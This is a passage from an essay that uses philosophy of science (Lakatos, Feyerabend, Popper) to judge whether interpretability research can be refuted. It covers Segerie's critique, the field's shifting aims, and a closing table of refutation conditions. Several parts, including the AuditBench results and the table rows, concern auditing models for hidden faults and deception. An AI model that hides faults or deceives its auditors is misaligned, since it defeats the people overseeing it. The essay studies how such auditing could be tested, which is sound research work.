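Segerie also complained that researchers had never settled what a feature is. A commenter replied that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy too, and that biologists learned a great deal by using them, including how fuzzy they are. Lakatos saw mathematicians learn from loosely defined concepts in the same way. Euler's conjecture holds that for any solid with flat faces, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces equals two. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

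Mathematicians can use this counterexample to find out which solids their proof covers, or they can save the conjecture by restricting it to solids for which the answer is two, which makes it true by definition. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake by defining a feature as whatever a good enough autoencoder finds. Then no failure by an autoencoder could count against the idea that networks are made of features.

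### How long may a programme keep failing?

In an essay for Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's standards have no practical force without a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. But Feyerabend also asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Any limit is therefore open to the objection that it condemns theories too soon, which Lakatos had himself made to Popper.

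Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone. He said scientists could continue with a degenerating programme if they admitted its failures. Feyerabend thought this reply conceded his point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops his comparison of Lakatos's methodology to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. It also notes that Lakatos's surviving letters contain threats to demolish Feyerabend but no answer to this argument.

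One of Lakatos's own cases shows the danger of judging a research programme early. In 1974 his colleague Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations of the same populations. Heredity couldn't explain these, and the environmental programme became the more successful of the two.

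Supporters of interpretability can nearly always respond to poor results by asking for more time. Google DeepMind can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment. Where the best available proxy tasks are very limited, it usually recommends waiting for more capable models. A reader of Segerie's critique thought much of it amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, and replied that people can just do better work. Each of these positions is reasonable, but no run of poor results would contradict any of them. A critic in the same thread had complained of too few successes in seven years, but assumed that interpretability's defenders had expected this and so would not change their minds. Amodei's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is unusual in having a deadline.

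A time limit does less harm if it limits effort without settling whether the programme is right. A funder can move most of its money after five years of poor results without concluding that networks can't be understood, and keep paying a few people in case the programme recovers. Feyerabend himself thought science advances when some people persist with a theory despite its difficulties while others develop rivals to it. Segerie also wanted some people to stay in interpretability, though he and its defenders disagree about how many.

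### When the aims changed

The modest aims predate the failures they might seem to excuse. Nanda's March 2022 list included auditing, with auditing for deception as a fallback, well before enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders began.

Calls for practical tasks followed in 2023. Stephen Casper argued on the AXRP podcast in May that if powerful AI may arrive soon, many people should be working on engineering applications. In August, Rohin Shah said he had become somewhat less excited about tracing by hand how a model performs a simple artificial task. He thought people still learned general facts about language models from such projects, but the projects kept using the same techniques. He preferred practical tasks, though he had some sympathy for colleagues who thought these would do less to solve basic problems such as superposition.

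By December 2023, sceptics in the debate that Greenblatt and colleagues published were arguing that Nanda and the junior researchers he supervised should prioritise immediately useful work, probably including work outside mechanistic interpretability.

These dates weaken the charge that the field invented modest aims after its ambitious ones failed. But stating an aim early doesn't mean the field acted on it early. Shah described the remedy in August 2023, but his colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity. The team didn't announce its new approach until December 2025, and Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later.

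### The motte-and-bailey charge

In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats under criticism to a modest one that few people would dispute (the motte), and returns to the bold claim afterwards. The terms come from a type of castle with a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend, the bailey, and a fortified mound, the motte, where the defenders retreat when someone attacks.

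Casper saw something like this in Richard Ngo's 2023 defence of interpretability. The motte was that it would be good to understand neural networks better. The bailey, which Casper doubted, was that the field's current research was providing understanding that would soon be useful for safety.

The charge is only partly fair to Ngo. His "best bet" claim was about this field in particular, and people can dispute it. But because he thought it was reason enough to do the work, he didn't have to show that the work would be useful soon, so he hasn't answered people who want practical results.

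It is harder to accuse a whole field of retreating to easier goals. Olah can hope to list every feature while Shah wants better debugging tools, and neither has retreated from anything. The accusation is stronger when a single organisation's goals become less ambitious. For example, Anthropic's 2026 goal of adding meaningful information to tests of behaviour is much easier to reach than Amodei's 2027 target. This could be sensible planning, but it would look less like a retreat if the company said whether it still expects to meet the 2027 target.

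Google DeepMind has a better defence, because it reported that its prediction about autoencoder probes had largely failed and then cut its work on the method. This meets Popper's standard, as well as Lakatos's demand that people admit the failures of their programme. The team now wants to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks as well.

After this disappointment, the team kept a narrower claim, that autoencoders are good at discovering things nobody was looking for. This claim needs a separate test, which for Lakatos is whether it predicts anything new. It predicts that autoencoders should help auditors who don't know what a model is hiding. The AuditBench study tested this in 2026 and found that autoencoders helped very little, although the researchers ran them only on generic prompts.

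Natural language autoencoders then did better than sparse autoencoders on one auditing task. Supporters can call that progress, but a critic can say that researchers have again replaced one method with another in a way that shields the agenda's core claims from refutation.

The field can succeed either by explaining models or by improving a safety measure. This also makes it harder to refute, because a project that fails at one can be counted as a success at the other. yogesh thinks tools that answer questions about a model's activity blur this distinction, since they work with the model's internals but may be closer to a learned interface than to an explanation of a mechanism. If researchers say before an experiment which kind of success they are pursuing, the experiment can fail by that standard.

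People who count different things can also reach opposite verdicts in the same year. Christopher Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025) that the number of success stories was rising fast. Four months later, Google DeepMind was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work. Both assessments can be right, because a field can produce many partial successes without getting much closer to a complete account of any large model.

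### The same test for the critics

Critics can also protect their claims from refutation. In the "I don't see how X" arguments that irritated Ngo, writers say only what they can imagine, so later success doesn't make the arguments false. Segerie did better when he claimed that interpretability only explains things after the event and asked for a counterexample, which would have refuted him.

Segerie wrote that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, it was unlikely to have used *only* interpretability. The word "only" makes this prediction almost impossible to refute, because hardly any serious investigation relies on one method. He would probably be right even if interpretability had supplied most of the evidence.

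"Better without it" has a similar weakness, because it doesn't specify the alternative. An experiment can refute the claim if it refers to the best alternative that exists today, but if it refers to the best that anyone might devise, a critic can answer every defeat by proposing a better prompt. Sometimes the critic will be right to do so, as in Marks's experiment on biographies, where simply deleting words worked about as well. But defenders can likewise say that an internal tool would have won with better prompts. Both sides would do better to agree on the methods and budget beforehand, and to treat any later improvement as a new comparison.

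A critic can also change what counts as interpretability. Segerie wasn't sure that steering vectors counted, and Google DeepMind doesn't describe its new programme as mechanistic interpretability proper. If critics assign every success in working with model internals to another field, mechanistic interpretability can only fail. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they count a simple probe as a success for years of work on sparse autoencoders. Casper's advice to judge different kinds of solution by the same standard applies to both sides.

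The standard for success can be so high that no partial result matters. One commenter on Segerie's critique argued that if AI can improve itself in a runaway loop, anything short of perfect alignment ends in extinction. Another believed that no method could keep very powerful AI safe in the long run, so no finding about a model's internals could have changed their mind. Someone pointed out in reply that this view was more pessimistic than that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, who thinks interpretability could help in principle.

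Others in the thread thought that several imperfect methods could together provide enough safety. But one commenter thought that properly checking even one feature of a model could be extremely hard, while accepting for the sake of argument that properly checking a random 95 per cent of them might give roughly a 95 per cent guarantee.

Segerie, at least, later put a probability on each of his own claims and withdrew some of them.

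### What would count against each aim

In the table, where nobody named a condition beforehand, the middle column gives one that follows from the aim itself.

| Aim or claim | What would count against it | Did anyone say so beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| List all features and circuits and check them for danger | Lists that keep missing important features, or labels that don't reveal what a feature does | Partly. In 2022 Olah named superposition as an obstacle and saw a significant chance of failure, but set no date |
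| Reverse engineer a whole model | Explanations that still fail strict tests after an agreed period | Partly. Greenblatt and Gao proposed tests, but nobody agreed on a period |
| Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Blind tests at the end of 2027 in which the tools miss most of the planted faults | Partly. Amodei gave a date but no way to count missed problems |
| Build more robust probes from autoencoder features | Ordinary probes that do better on unfamiliar prompts | Yes. Google DeepMind made the prediction before testing it |
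| Use autoencoders to discover the unexpected | Auditors who find no more hidden faults with them than with simpler tools | No. The narrower claim followed the disappointing probe results, and others tested it later |
| Audit finished models for deception | Audits that find no more with access to internals than without it, for the same effort | No. Nanda's list gave no such condition |
| Predict what future systems will do | Forecasts from internals that are no better than forecasts from ordinary tests | Partly. Segerie asked for a counterexample in 2023, but supporters named no forecast to check |
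| Find a model's goal and replace it | Models with no separate part that holds a goal | Yes. A commenter raised this possibility in 2023 |
| Solve practical proxy tasks | Simpler methods that work as well, or successes that don't carry over to later models | Yes for single projects, no for the programme as a whole |
| Understanding AI is bound to help | Other work that reduces risk more for the same effort | No. Segerie made the comparison only in reply |
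| Critics: other methods do the same jobs better | Fair tests that internal methods win against the best existing alternative | No. Segerie never fixed the alternative |
| Critics: auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | A tool that reliably exposes deception nobody trained into the model on purpose | Partly. Segerie used Hubinger's scale of tools, on which only the top two levels would do |
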